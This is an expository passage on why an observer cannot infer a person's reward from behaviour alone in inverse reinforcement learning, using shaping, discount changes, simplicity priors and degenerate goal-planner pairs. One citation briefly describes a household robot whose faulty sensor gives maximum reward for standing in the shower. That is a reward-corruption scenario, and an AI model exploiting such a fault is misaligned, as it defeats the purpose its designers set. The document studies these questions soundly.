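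The two rewards disagree after the swap because the table gives the 9 points for the action "go", while shaping gives them for arriving in the café. If the reward function also recorded where each action led, the points would move to "stay" after the swap, and the two rewards would still agree. But before the swap, going from home always led to the café, so her behaviour could not show whether the points were for the action or the arrival.

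Skalse and Abate use this gap to prove a result that holds for perfect, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy choice. A reward that fits the old behaviour may recommend the wrong policy in a new environment, even if the rules for how states change are only slightly different there. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards that fit the same behaviour can be at a distance of 1 under the new rules, even if the rules have changed in only one state.

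They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, if actions have any effect on what happens next. In the café example, a potential of 20 gives a shaped reward of 18 points for going to the café, −1 for each step of staying and −19 for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.9, going and staying is still the best plan. At 0.99, the losses from staying add up to 100 points, and the person would lose points even if she left at the first opportunity. Staying at home is therefore best under the shaped reward, although going to the café is still best under the original.

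### Watching the same person elsewhere

Amin and Singh distinguish representational ambiguity, the harmless freedom to rescale a reward or add a constant to it, from experimental ambiguity, which new environments can resolve. The ambiguity between the two café rewards is experimental, since seeing what the person does after the swap would resolve it. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh's result covers perfect planners whose reward depends only on the state.

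Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are typically enough if choices are noisy. The person must have the same reward in both environments and make maximum-entropy choices with a known noise level. The observer must know both policies, both discount factors and how states change in each environment.

The environments must also differ in the right way, which Cao and colleagues call being value-distinguishing. Let w be a function of the state for the first environment and w̃ one for the second. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

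w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this as the absence of any non-trivial pair of shaping potentials that fits both environments.

The café environments before and after the swap meet the condition. The actions in the café have the same effects in both environments, so w and w̃ must be equal. Because the actions at home are swapped, w must then have the same value at home as in the café. Watching the person in both environments would therefore determine her reward up to a constant.

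By the theorem, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant. If none fits, the observer learns that an assumption is wrong. This can happen even with two states and two actions, because the two policies supply four numbers while the reward has only three unknowns apart from the constant.

A change in patience can also be enough to tell the two rewards apart. Suppose the observer finds a second person with Nora's reward but a discount factor of 0.5. If Nora exercises because she wants to be fit and b is 2, the second person will exercise on 50% of evenings. If Nora enjoys exercise itself, the second person will exercise on 69% of evenings, as she does.

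A known deadline has a similar effect. If fitness stops mattering to Nora after a deadline, she has no future to consider on the last evening before it. With b at 2, she would watch television 73% of the time that evening, whereas someone who simply enjoyed exercise would still exercise 69% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that if a reward stays the same over time, repeated observation up to a known end determines it up to a constant, under certain conditions on how actions lead from one state to another. In Nora's environment, a horizon of two evenings would be long enough.

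Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study several experts who share a reward but face different rules or discount factors. Rawat and Rust add that the experts' behaviour can be enough to find good policies in a new environment even when it doesn't fully determine the reward. The observer only needs to resolve the differences in reward that affect which policies are good there.

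### More observations or more varied ones

Even when two environments are enough in theory, the amount of data needed depends on how different they are. In Nora's case, the observer can find b by dividing the difference in the log-odds of exercise by the difference in the discount factors. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the divisor is 0.4. If they are 0.9 and 0.89, it is 0.01, which magnifies any error in the log-odds 40 times as much. Estimating b with a typical error of 0.1 takes about 5,400 evenings from each person in the first case and about 9.3 million in the second. Cao and colleagues warn that this kind of instability can be decisive in practice, since estimated policies always contain some error.

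With only one environment, observing more evenings doesn't help tell these rewards apart. The fast rates that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove are consistent with this, because their measure excludes errors that leave behaviour unchanged.

The same problem arises when someone's behaviour depends on what others do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds noisily, such as rangers who plan patrols and poachers who respond to them. If the rangers never change how often they patrol, the poachers' behaviour reveals only each site's average payoff under that pattern.

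For example, one poacher might gain 10 points from an unguarded site and lose 10 if the site is guarded, while another gains or loses 2. If rangers guard the site on half of all nights, it is worth zero points on average to both poachers, and they behave identically. If the rangers cut patrols to one night in ten, the site is worth an average of 8 points to the first poacher and 1.6 to the second.

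Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method guarantees the leader a better than even chance of keeping its loss below a certain positive amount, however much data it collects from a single fixed policy. If the leader chooses its policies to be informative, and the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. No method can improve on that rate in general.

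### Assumptions in place of new data

Economists can seldom move people between environments at will, so they often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. This is called an anchor action. If its reward is 0, the formula for the reward becomes an equation for v:

v(s) = γ E[v(s′)] − λ log π(anchor | s)

Here, s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. The equation has only one solution, and once the observer knows v, the formula gives all the other rewards.

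Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust consider it "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor gives the wrong reward while still fitting behaviour perfectly. Nora's case supports their warning. If the observer sets the reward for exercise to 0 whether or not she is fit, the equation gives v the same value in both states. Television then gets −0.8 in both, and fitness gets no value, although the true b is 2.

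The mistake would show up if the new workout that makes Nora permanently fit became available. Once she was fit, she would have no reason to exercise and would watch television on 73% of evenings, but the observer would expect her to keep exercising on 69% of evenings.

Some anchors are easier to defend. In Rust's study of decisions about bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the model includes the cost of a new one. Rawat and Rust also describe work by Lee and colleagues on readers of serialised fiction. A reader who abandons a story gets no further reward from it, so quitting has a natural value of zero.

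Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the café example, this rules out the shaped reward, which differs between staying and going. In 2018, Fu and colleagues used this assumption in a method that tries to learn the reward and the potential separately. Rawat and Rust describe a test of this method on a simulated four-legged ant with two legs disabled. A policy trained only to imitate the original behaviour failed completely, but the learned reward allowed the ant to develop a new crawling gait.

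Kang shows that the method's guarantee also requires deterministic rules, a suitable pattern of connections between states, and training that reaches an exact optimum. The assumption about rewards can be wrong. If the observer assumed that Nora cared only about being fit and was indifferent between the two activities, the inferred b would be 0.89 instead of 2.

Some predictions don't need any of these assumptions. Suppose someone offers Nora a prize worth 1 point to her for each evening of exercise. If two rewards differ by a potential, they still differ by the same potential after the prize is added to both, so they still predict the same behaviour. Nora will exercise on 86% of evenings whether she wants to be fit or simply enjoys exercise. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that important classes of predictions don't need the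 assumptions either.

### Unknown beliefs and unknown patience

So far, the observer has known how patient Nora is and what she believes about the effects of her actions. Rawat and Rust treat the discount factor, the reward and these beliefs as all unknown. For Nora, that means one discount factor, four rewards and four beliefs about how likely she is to be fit tomorrow (one for each action in each state), while her policy still supplies only two numbers.

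Suppose Nora believes that an evening of exercise makes her fit with probability p and that an evening of television never does. If television is 1 point more enjoyable than exercise, the log-odds that she exercises are γpb − 1, where γ is her patience and b is how much she cares about fitness. The observer can learn the product γpb, but not the individual factors. Nora exercises on 69% of evenings if γ is 0.9, p is 1 and b is 2. She exercises just as often if she cares twice as much about fitness but either thinks exercise works only half the time or is half as patient.

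Nora needs different help in each of these cases. If exercise always works and she underestimates it, telling her that it always works would raise her rate of exercise from 69% to 93%. If her beliefs are already correct, she would learn nothing new.

Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. They can then estimate those beliefs by recording what happens after each action. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. Economists often fix the discount factor in advance as well, though Rawat and Rust cite Abbring and Daljord's proof that choices can reveal it under rational expectations and certain restrictions on rewards. Yao and colleagues have shown that people with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

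Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. In research that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues studied where professional tennis players direct their serves. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, though rewards are rarely this obvious outside games. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning.

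### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Unknown beliefs can make behaviour unpredictable even when the reward is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that chooses the best decision according to its internal model of cause and effect. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their outcomes, including the reward. In the observed environment, the agent correctly predicts the effects of all its decisions.

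In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Treatment A succeeds for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so the system chooses A. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have blood pressure at a particular level. The system then chooses treatments for a new group of patients, who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level.

Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observed so far. Under one, A would succeed for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. Under the other, A would succeed for 40% and B for 80%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so can't predict the system's next choice. The old data narrow the possibilities a little, since the advantage that the system attributes to A must lie between −40 and +80 percentage points, rather than between −100 and +100.

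They derive exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Roughly, the new circumstances must have been common enough in the old environment. In an example like this one, where the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, more than half of the original patients must already have had the level that the drug imposes. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range further, if the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in each one. If the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, and the observer doesn't know how the agent interprets the change, the observer can't rule out any decision from past behaviour.

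These bounds depend on the observer seeing the reward. Suppose instead that the medical system pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the recorded measure at least 90% of the time when the record shows a patient as healthy. The possible advantage of A then ranges from −64 to +82 points. If the observer can't assume any link between the two measures, the range is −100 to +100, as it was before the observer had seen the system treat anyone.

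## Whether simplicity can pick the right reward among those that fit equally well

An observer who wants to advise Nora has to work with some reward, even when many fit her behaviour equally well. A method can select one of these rewards without identifying the one she actually has. For example, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a particular least-squares reward as its target, while acknowledging that behaviour doesn't determine the true reward. More data brings the estimate closer to that target, which may differ from Nora's own reward.

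Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit, then use it as if it were the true one. Preferring shorter descriptions at least gives a reason for the choice, but it won't always single out one reward. For example, someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A, and the two explanations are about equally long.

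### Small and sparse rewards

To exclude the constant reward, which fits any behaviour, Ng and Russell proposed maximising a margin minus a penalty. The margin is the gap in long-run value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and it encourages a reward that is zero in most states, as The Gradient explains.

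In the café example, suppose the reward depends only on where the person is, and let it be c in the café and h at home, both between 0 and 1. From either place, ending up in the café is worth c − h more than ending up at home. The method therefore maximises 2(c − h) − w(c + h), where w is the weight of the penalty. This gives the true reward, c = 1 and h = 0, for any w below 2, but zero in both places for any w above 2.

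Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, prove that there is always a critical weight above which the method returns the zero reward. This is the simplest reward, and only the margin keeps the method from returning it. They suggest searching for a weight just below the critical value. In a test on a 16 × 16 grid, they set the weight by hand, and the recovered reward had a similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where a random reward would score about 0. The best actions under the two rewards matched in 94% of cells.

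The large margin is an assumption, since a person's favourite option may be only slightly better than the next best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead picks the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy. This requires the observer to know or assume that the baseline is much worse than the demonstrators' behaviour.

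The method can also return a zero reward when a person pursues several goals in turn, because that may be the only single reward that fits all her actions. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by dividing the record into segments and finding a reward for each. In a simulated game of snake, the method located the food correctly in every segment, but they had supplied the times when the food moved.

### Fewest changes and fewest features

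In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) also infer when the reward changes. Their simulated agent might explore for a while, get thirsty and head for water, then go home. They assume the agent makes maximum-entropy choices up to a known end time. A reward that changes at every step can fit any such behaviour, so they look for the reward that fits with the fewest changes.

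The algorithm works backwards from the last step. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, records a change at the start of that stretch, and repeats the search from there. It locates each change by repeatedly halving the range of steps in which the change could lie, and each check involves solving a set of linear equations.

This always gives the smallest possible number of changes. Whether one reward can explain a stretch doesn't depend on what the agent wants afterwards, because adding the same potential at every step can make up for any difference in later values while keeping the reward constant. The algorithm can therefore make each stretch as long as possible without needing extra changes elsewhere. No other solution can reach further back from the end with the same number of changes, so none can cover the whole record with fewer.

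Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps, with five changes at random times. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes for each of ten reward functions. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded trajectories, it needed eight million trajectories to do as well. With one million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. It never found more changes than there were, so its errors all made the answer too simple.

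Shehab and colleagues also tried a prior that favours few features. It assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features that the observer doesn't know beforehand. If the rewards for successive steps are the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Rank is hard to minimise directly, so they minimised the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a standard substitute that can be minimised efficiently.

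In this test, the true reward had two features, being at home and being at the water, with weights that drifted over time. Shehab and colleagues inferred the reward from the exact policy in an open grid, then used it to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers and in one with "sticky" cells, where any action has an 80% chance of leaving the agent in place. They compared the results with those of dynamic IRL, by Ashwood and colleagues, and maximum-entropy IRL, by Ziebart and colleagues. The scores below are log-likelihoods of the behaviour that the true reward would produce, so higher (less negative) is better.

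| Basis for the prediction | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Policy from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The reward with few features came close to the true reward in both grids. With barriers, the other two methods did worse than reusing the old policy, so a badly chosen reward can be less useful than none. However, Shehab and colleagues built the true rewards to have exactly the kind of simplicity that each prior favours. Their results are good evidence that the methods work when the prior is correct, but they don't show how often it is correct for people.

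### Why no rule is right for everyone

Skalse and Abate prove that if rewards fit the data equally well but differ in what the observer wants to know, no rule for choosing among them can always give the right answer. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R produces, such as a policy, and let g(R) be what the observer wants to know, such as the best policy in a new environment. A selection rule I takes data x and returns a reward that fits them, so f(I(x)) = x. The theorem says that the chosen reward has the same g as the true reward, whatever the true reward is, if and only if any two rewards that produce the same data also have the same g.

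To prove this, suppose R₁ and R₂ both produce the data x. The rule depends only on x, so it returns the same reward, I(x), in both cases. If I(x) has the right g in both cases, then g(I(x)) equals both g(R₁) and g(R₂), so g(R₁) = g(R₂). Conversely, suppose rewards that produce the same data always have the same g. The reward I(x) produces the same data as the true reward, so it has the right g, whichever rule the observer uses.

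The argument applies to any rule, whether it picks the shortest program, the sparsest reward or the first reward in alphabetical order. The choice of rule can affect which people it is right for, but not whether it can be right for everyone.

A rule might still do well if the reward it picks is only slightly wrong. Suppose two rewards a distance D apart fit the same data. By the triangle inequality, any reward the rule picks is at least D/2 from one of them. Picking one of the two could be wrong by the full D, so the best rule can at most halve the worst-case error, by picking a reward midway between them.

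The simplest reward is often not in the middle of the range that fits the data. If Nora's observer knows only that b, the value of being fit, lies between 0 and 2, a preference for simplicity would favour b = 0, which could be wrong by 2, whereas b = 1 could be wrong by at most 1. Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing the reward that minimises the largest possible loss, and find that this reward may not fit the data. For instance, if b had to be either 0 or 2, their method would still choose 1, although the observer would know it was false.

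Halving a large error may not help much. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a person who steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward gives 3 points for landing directly to the right and nothing for landing diagonally. Another takes away 3 points for landing directly to the right and gives 3 for landing on either diagonal. A step to the right earns 1 point on average under both rewards, and if steps to the left have the opposite rewards, the two produce the same behaviour.

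If the floor dries and every step goes straight, the first reward gives 3 points for going right and the second takes away 3. The average of the two also fits the old behaviour, but it gives 0 points for every step on the dry floor. An observer who chose the average would have no advice to offer, though they would avoid recommending the worst direction.

### Restricting the candidates

Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who knows something about the true reward. When the environment changes, every true reward has some rival that fits the old behaviour but differs greatly from the true reward under the new rules. Assuming that the true reward is an ordinary one doesn't exclude this rival. The observer gains only if the true reward lies in a restricted set and the observer searches only that set. This may rule out at least one reward in some pairs that fit the same behaviour.

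One of their examples is the set of rewards that depend only on the state and the action. This set excludes both rewards on the slippery grid, because they depend on where the person lands. One remaining candidate gives 1 point for choosing right and takes away 1 for choosing left. Under this reward, going right is best on the dry floor. If the person dislikes landing directly to the right, the restriction has removed the true reward, and she loses 3 points a step by going right.

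Nor does this restriction remove all the ambiguity, since it still allows both café rewards and every value of b for Nora.

Their other example is the set of rewards that are non-zero for only a single transition (one state, one action and one next state). No two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, because a potential changes the reward for many transitions at once. The results that rule out reliable transfer to a different discount factor therefore don't apply to this set. But few human aims have this form. Nora's reward doesn't, because she gets some reward every time she watches television and some from being fit, whatever she does.

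Restricting the form of the reward can also make the inference more fragile. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if rewards can take any form within fixed bounds, a small error in the estimated rules of the environment changes the set of fitting rewards only slightly. This doesn't hold if rewards can depend only on the state. Suppose one action leads to place A or place B with equal probability, and another leads to A with a probability of 51% and to B otherwise. A person who chooses the second action must prefer A. If the observer estimates the 51% as 49%, the same choice implies that she prefers B. Without the restriction, a reward that favours A could still fit her choice by including a small reward for the action itself.

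The restricted set doesn't have to contain everyone's reward. Suppose it contains the true rewards of 95% of people, the learner always returns a reward from the set if one fits, and no two rewards in the set produce the same behaviour while differing in ways that matter. The learner is then right for at least 95% of people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this argument for sparse rewards, and Skalse and Abate extend it to rewards of low complexity. The 95% is an assumption of the theorem and has to come from knowledge of what people value.

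### When the shorter reward is wrong

Simplicity fails to pick the right reward for Nora's noisy policy. She exercises on 69% of evenings, whether or not she is fit. Suppose the observer writes each reward as a list of terms, leaving out any that are zero. Her true reward has two terms, 1 point for television and 2 for being fit. Two rewards with only one term fit her policy just as well, one giving 0.8 points for exercise and the other giving 0.89 for being fit.

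If each term takes ten bits to state and these are the only candidates, the true reward has a probability of about 0.05%, no matter how many evenings the observer watches. The two shorter rewards are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one of them over the other.

The choice of reward matters once the workout that makes Nora permanently fit becomes available. Her best plan is to do it once and then watch television, which is worth 27 points. An assistant that believed she enjoyed exercise for its own sake would send her to exercise every evening, which is worth 18. If she were left to herself after the first session, she would exercise on 27% of evenings, compared with 69% under the exercise reward and 50% under the fitness reward. The true reward takes ten more bits to describe than either of these, and the evidence from her behaviour would offset that in about 19 evenings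 against the exercise reward and about 63 against the fitness reward.

The same prior would have been right about someone who enjoys exercise and cares about nothing else here. Whether the prior is a good guide therefore depends on how many people with this policy are like her and how many are like Nora, which is a fact about people, not about description lengths. It also depends on the description language, because a language with a single short term for Nora's combination of wishes would make her reward as short as the others.

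We have some reason to doubt that people's rewards are usually the shortest that fit their behaviour. Metelli and colleagues note that human behaviour is usually the product of many objectives, which may conflict, as Nora's do. Recording thousands more people in the same environment wouldn't show how common such conflicts are, because people with and without them can behave the same way there.

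## Why the simplest split of behaviour into goal and planner can be degenerate

An observer who doesn't know Nora's planner has to infer it along with her reward, and a preference for short descriptions may then lead to an absurd account of her. Armstrong and Mindermann study the most favourable case, in which the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, so a wrong answer can't be due to a lack of data.

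Rewards here lie between −1 and 1, which only fixes the scale, and the policy is deterministic, meaning it picks one action in each state. Determinism is a convenience, since a state can include a person's whole history and a pseudo-random policy can imitate noise. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if p turns R into π, written p(R) = π.

### Any reward fits any policy

In this notation, the theorem mentioned earlier is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, because p can ignore R and return π. Nora's evenings of television are therefore compatible with a love of exercise, or with a reward for something she has never thought about.

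Nora has two actions in each of two states, so her environment allows four policies. If an observer considers ten rewards, a planner is a list that assigns one of the four policies to each reward, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 planners. For any one of the ten rewards, exactly a quarter of the planners produce Nora's policy, which is television in both states. An observer who gives every planner the same weight will therefore find her policy equally probable under all ten rewards, and learning it will not change how the observer ranks them.

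Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. To learn anything about the reward, the observer must assume that some planners are more likely than others.

### How much an assistant could lose

There may also be no compromise that turns out tolerably well whatever Nora wants. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that none exists in a closely related problem, where a learner sees its rewards through a faulty channel. One of their examples is a household robot whose sensor shows the maximum reward whenever the robot stands in the shower. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the reading in the shower is wrong or the reading for baking cakes is.

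Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating the planner as the source of human error. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward.

The proof compares a reward with its negative. Let R be the reward with the largest gap M − m, where M is the value of the best policy and m is the value of the worst. This gap is the largest possible regret. If the assistant's policy is worth V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R, the assistant's policy is worth −V, and the best policy is the one that was worst under R, now worth −m, so the regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half that gap. We can't tell from Nora's behaviour whether her reward is R or −R, because for each reward there is a planner that turns it into her policy.

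In Nora's environment, the gap between the best and worst policies is widest for a reward such as 1 point for television and −1 for exercise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is worth 10 and the worst −10, so any policy the assistant chooses could have a regret of at least 10. Choosing television every evening would have a regret of 20 if she hates television and loves exercise. Tossing a coin each evening has a regret of 10 under this reward or its reverse, but 14.5 if Nora starts unfit, gains 1 point for watching television while unfit, and loses 1 point in every other case.

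*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar bound for much smaller sets of rewards. Suppose one candidate reward gives a point for each evening spent fit, another gives a point for each evening spent unfit, and all evenings count equally. The best compromise is to alternate between the two states, which loses half the attainable value under either reward.

These are worst cases, and they depend on the observer treating both a reward and its opposite as plausible. A prior that made one of them very improbable would remove the difficulty. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper saw little new in the regret theorem and thought the paper's main contribution was showing that a preference for simplicity doesn't provide such a prior.

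### Three degenerate pairs

Nora's policy is too uniform to make a good test, so this example uses her brother Leo, who has the same two states and two actions. He watches television when he is unfit and exercises when he is fit. People who know him would say that he wants to be fit but loses heart when he is out of shape. On this account, his goal gives him 1 point for television and 2 for being fit, and his planner works well when he is fit but chooses television when he is not. This goal and planner are the intended pair. Once unfit, he stays unfit, which is worth 10. Exercising every evening would be worth 18, so his regret is 8. Once fit, he keeps exercising, which is the best he can do.

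Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs using only the policy:

- The zero-reward pair has a planner that ignores the reward and returns Leo's policy, together with a reward of 0 everywhere.
- The greedy pair has a planner that picks the action with the highest reward tonight, together with a reward of 1 for doing what Leo does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy pair has a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward tonight, together with a reward of −1 for doing what Leo does and 0 for anything else.

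| State and action | Leo's choice | Zero reward | Greedy reward | Anti-greedy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit, television | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Unfit, exercise | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit, television | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit, exercise | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The zero-reward pair produces Leo's policy because its planner can't return anything else. The greedy planner picks the action with the higher reward, which is television (1 against 0) when Leo is unfit and exercise (1 against 0) when he is fit. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lower reward, which is television (−1 against 0) when he is unfit and exercise (−1 against 0) when he is fit. All three pairs therefore fit his behaviour exactly.

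The three rewards lead to very different advice. Under the zero reward, nothing that happens to Leo matters, so an assistant has no reason to do anything. Under the greedy reward, he already gets the most he can, so his regret is 0 in both states. Under the anti-greedy reward, he makes a mistake every evening and loses a point. He could avoid the loss by always doing the opposite, so his regret is 10.

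For Nora, the greedy reward gives 1 point for television and 0 for exercise, which is the same reward as in the television account. A degenerate reward can therefore look sensible for a person with a simple habit. For Leo, the same method rewards television when he is unfit and exercise when he is fit, merely because that is what he does.

The construction also works for noisy behaviour. The planner that ignores its input can return probabilities instead of fixed choices, and a noisy greedy planner can use the log-probability rewards that Rawat and Rust call a trivial estimator.

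### Building the degenerate pairs from any other pair

To show that these pairs have short descriptions, Armstrong and Mindermann derive them from other pairs in a few simple steps, which they call basic operations. One operation turns a planner p into −p, which does with any reward R what p would do with −R, so (−p)(R) = p(−R).

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A planner | That planner with a zero reward |
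| f₂ | A reward | That reward with the greedy planner |
| f₃ | A planner–reward pair | The policy that the pair produces |
| f₄ | A planner–reward pair | The pair with both signs reversed |
| f₅ | A policy | A planner that always returns that policy |
| f₆ | A policy | A reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 otherwise |

Applying f₃, f₅ and then f₁ to any compatible pair produces the zero-reward pair. Applying f₃, f₆ and then f₂ produces the greedy pair, and applying f₄ to that produces the anti-greedy pair. Applying f₄ alone is a fourth conversion.

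A programming language is c-reasonable if none of the four conversions adds more than c bits to the shortest description of any pair. Two pairs have comparable complexity if the lengths of their shortest descriptions differ by at most c bits. A pair is among the simplest if its shortest description is at most c bits longer than that of the simplest compatible pair.

The constant c is plausibly small in ordinary languages. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop over the actions and a comparison with the best one found so far. The instructions for each conversion are also the same length whether the policy covers two states or a whole human life. But Armstrong and Mindermann don't calculate c for any language. The reviewer of the earlier draft asked for an upper bound on the corresponding constant, without which "comparable" could include very large differences.

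Their Proposition 7 states that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, and its proof has four steps. Let m be the length of the shortest pair compatible with Leo's policy.

1. Take the shortest program for that pair and add an instruction to apply its planner to its reward. Since the pair is compatible, the result is Leo's policy.
2. Add instructions to build a planner that always returns this policy, and to attach a zero reward. The result is the zero-reward pair.
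3. The language is c-reasonable, so the shortest description of the zero-reward pair has at most m + c bits.
4. The zero-reward pair is itself compatible with the policy, so its description can't be shorter than m bits.

The length of the zero-reward pair is therefore between m and m + c. The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, using the other conversions in step 2.

The conversions also add at most c bits if we start from the intended pair instead of the shortest one. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the intended pair, no matter how concisely someone describes Leo's values and weaknesses.

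### A twin with opposite values

Reversing both signs of a pair leaves its policy unchanged, since −p(−R) = p(R). Every account of Leo therefore has a twin that predicts the same behaviour but gives him the opposite values. Reversing the signs adds at most c bits, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so the twins differ in length by at most c bits. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 8.

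The twin of Leo's intended pair has a reward that subtracts 1 point for watching television and 2 for being fit. Under this reward, the best he can do is stay unfit and watch television, which is worth −10. Once he is fit, exercising every evening is worth −20, while returning to television is worth −12. His regret is therefore 0 when he is unfit and 8 when he is fit, the reverse of his regret under the intended pair. An assistant that acted on the twin's reward would leave him on the sofa when he was unfit and stop him exercising when he was fit.

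Small differences in length can reverse an assistant's advice. Suppose the assistant considers only the intended pair and its twin, and maximises the probability-weighted average of their rewards. If the intended pair is one bit shorter, its probability is two thirds and the average is one third of the intended reward, which leads to the same advice as the intended reward. If the twin is one bit shorter, the average is one third of the opposite reward, and the assistant gives Leo the worst possible advice. Proposition 8 limits the difference in length but doesn't determine which pair is shorter.

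### What the lengths do to the odds

Suppose the shortest pair compatible with Leo's full policy takes 1,000 bits and c is 30. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,030 bits. If the intended pair takes 1,200 bits, it is at least 170 bits longer than each degenerate pair. A prior that halves the weight for every extra bit therefore gives each degenerate pair at least 2¹⁷⁰ (about 10⁵¹) times the weight of the intended pair.

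Leo's behaviour can't change this ratio, because every compatible pair gives a probability of 1 to everything he does, so each evening multiplies all their weights by 1. If the degenerate pairs had made different predictions, the observer could have closed the 170-bit gap fairly quickly. In the earlier example of noisy choice, each evening favoured the true hypothesis by 0.67 bits on average, and at that rate closing the gap would have taken about 250 evenings.

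Averaging over all the pairs wouldn't solve the problem either. The zero reward adds nothing to an average. The greedy and anti-greedy rewards cancel out if their descriptions are the same length, but if the greedy pair is one bit shorter, half its weight remains. That remainder outweighs the intended pair by a factor of at least 2¹⁷⁰, so the assistant would advise Leo to carry on as he is. If the anti-greedy pair is one bit shorter, the assistant would advise him to do the opposite of whatever he does.

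The two propositions don't establish that the intended pair is as long as 1,200 bits. If it took 1,010, the degenerate pairs could be up to 20 bits longer, and the intended pair could be up to about a million times as probable under the prior as each of them. If the intended pair were the shortest, that factor could be as high as 2³⁰, about a billion. Armstrong and Mindermann count pairs within c bits of each other as comparable, but a 30-bit difference is enough to decide between two pairs when no evidence can change the odds.

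For the prior to fail as badly as in the example, the intended pair must be much longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as Conjecture 9 and support it with qualitative arguments, because a "reasonable" pair is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and nobody has formally defined this. A formal definition would probably solve the original problem, since an algorithm could then search for the most reasonable pair.

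The earlier draft used a version of the conjecture as a premise in a formal theorem. The reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, but found the explanation in the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the published paper for the claim that a bias towards simplicity is not enough to recover true preferences in general. The propositions show that the intended pair is at most c bits simpler than any of the degenerate pairs, but concluding that the degenerate pairs are simpler also requires the conjecture.

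### Penalising only half of the pair

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that counting only the length of the reward, or only the length of the planner, would not avoid the degenerate pairs. The zero-reward pair has the simplest possible reward, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs have planners about as simple as planners can be.

Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, since each has nearly all its information in one half. But it is easy to construct other degenerate pairs that divide the information more evenly. In Leo's case, the planner could choose television whenever he is unfit, whatever the reward, and act greedily when he is fit. The reward could then be 1 for exercising when fit and 0 for everything else. For a longer policy, the states could be divided between these two methods in whatever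 proportion the rule required. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that such a mixture might not be the simplest balanced pair, but they see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler.

### Watching Leo in more environments

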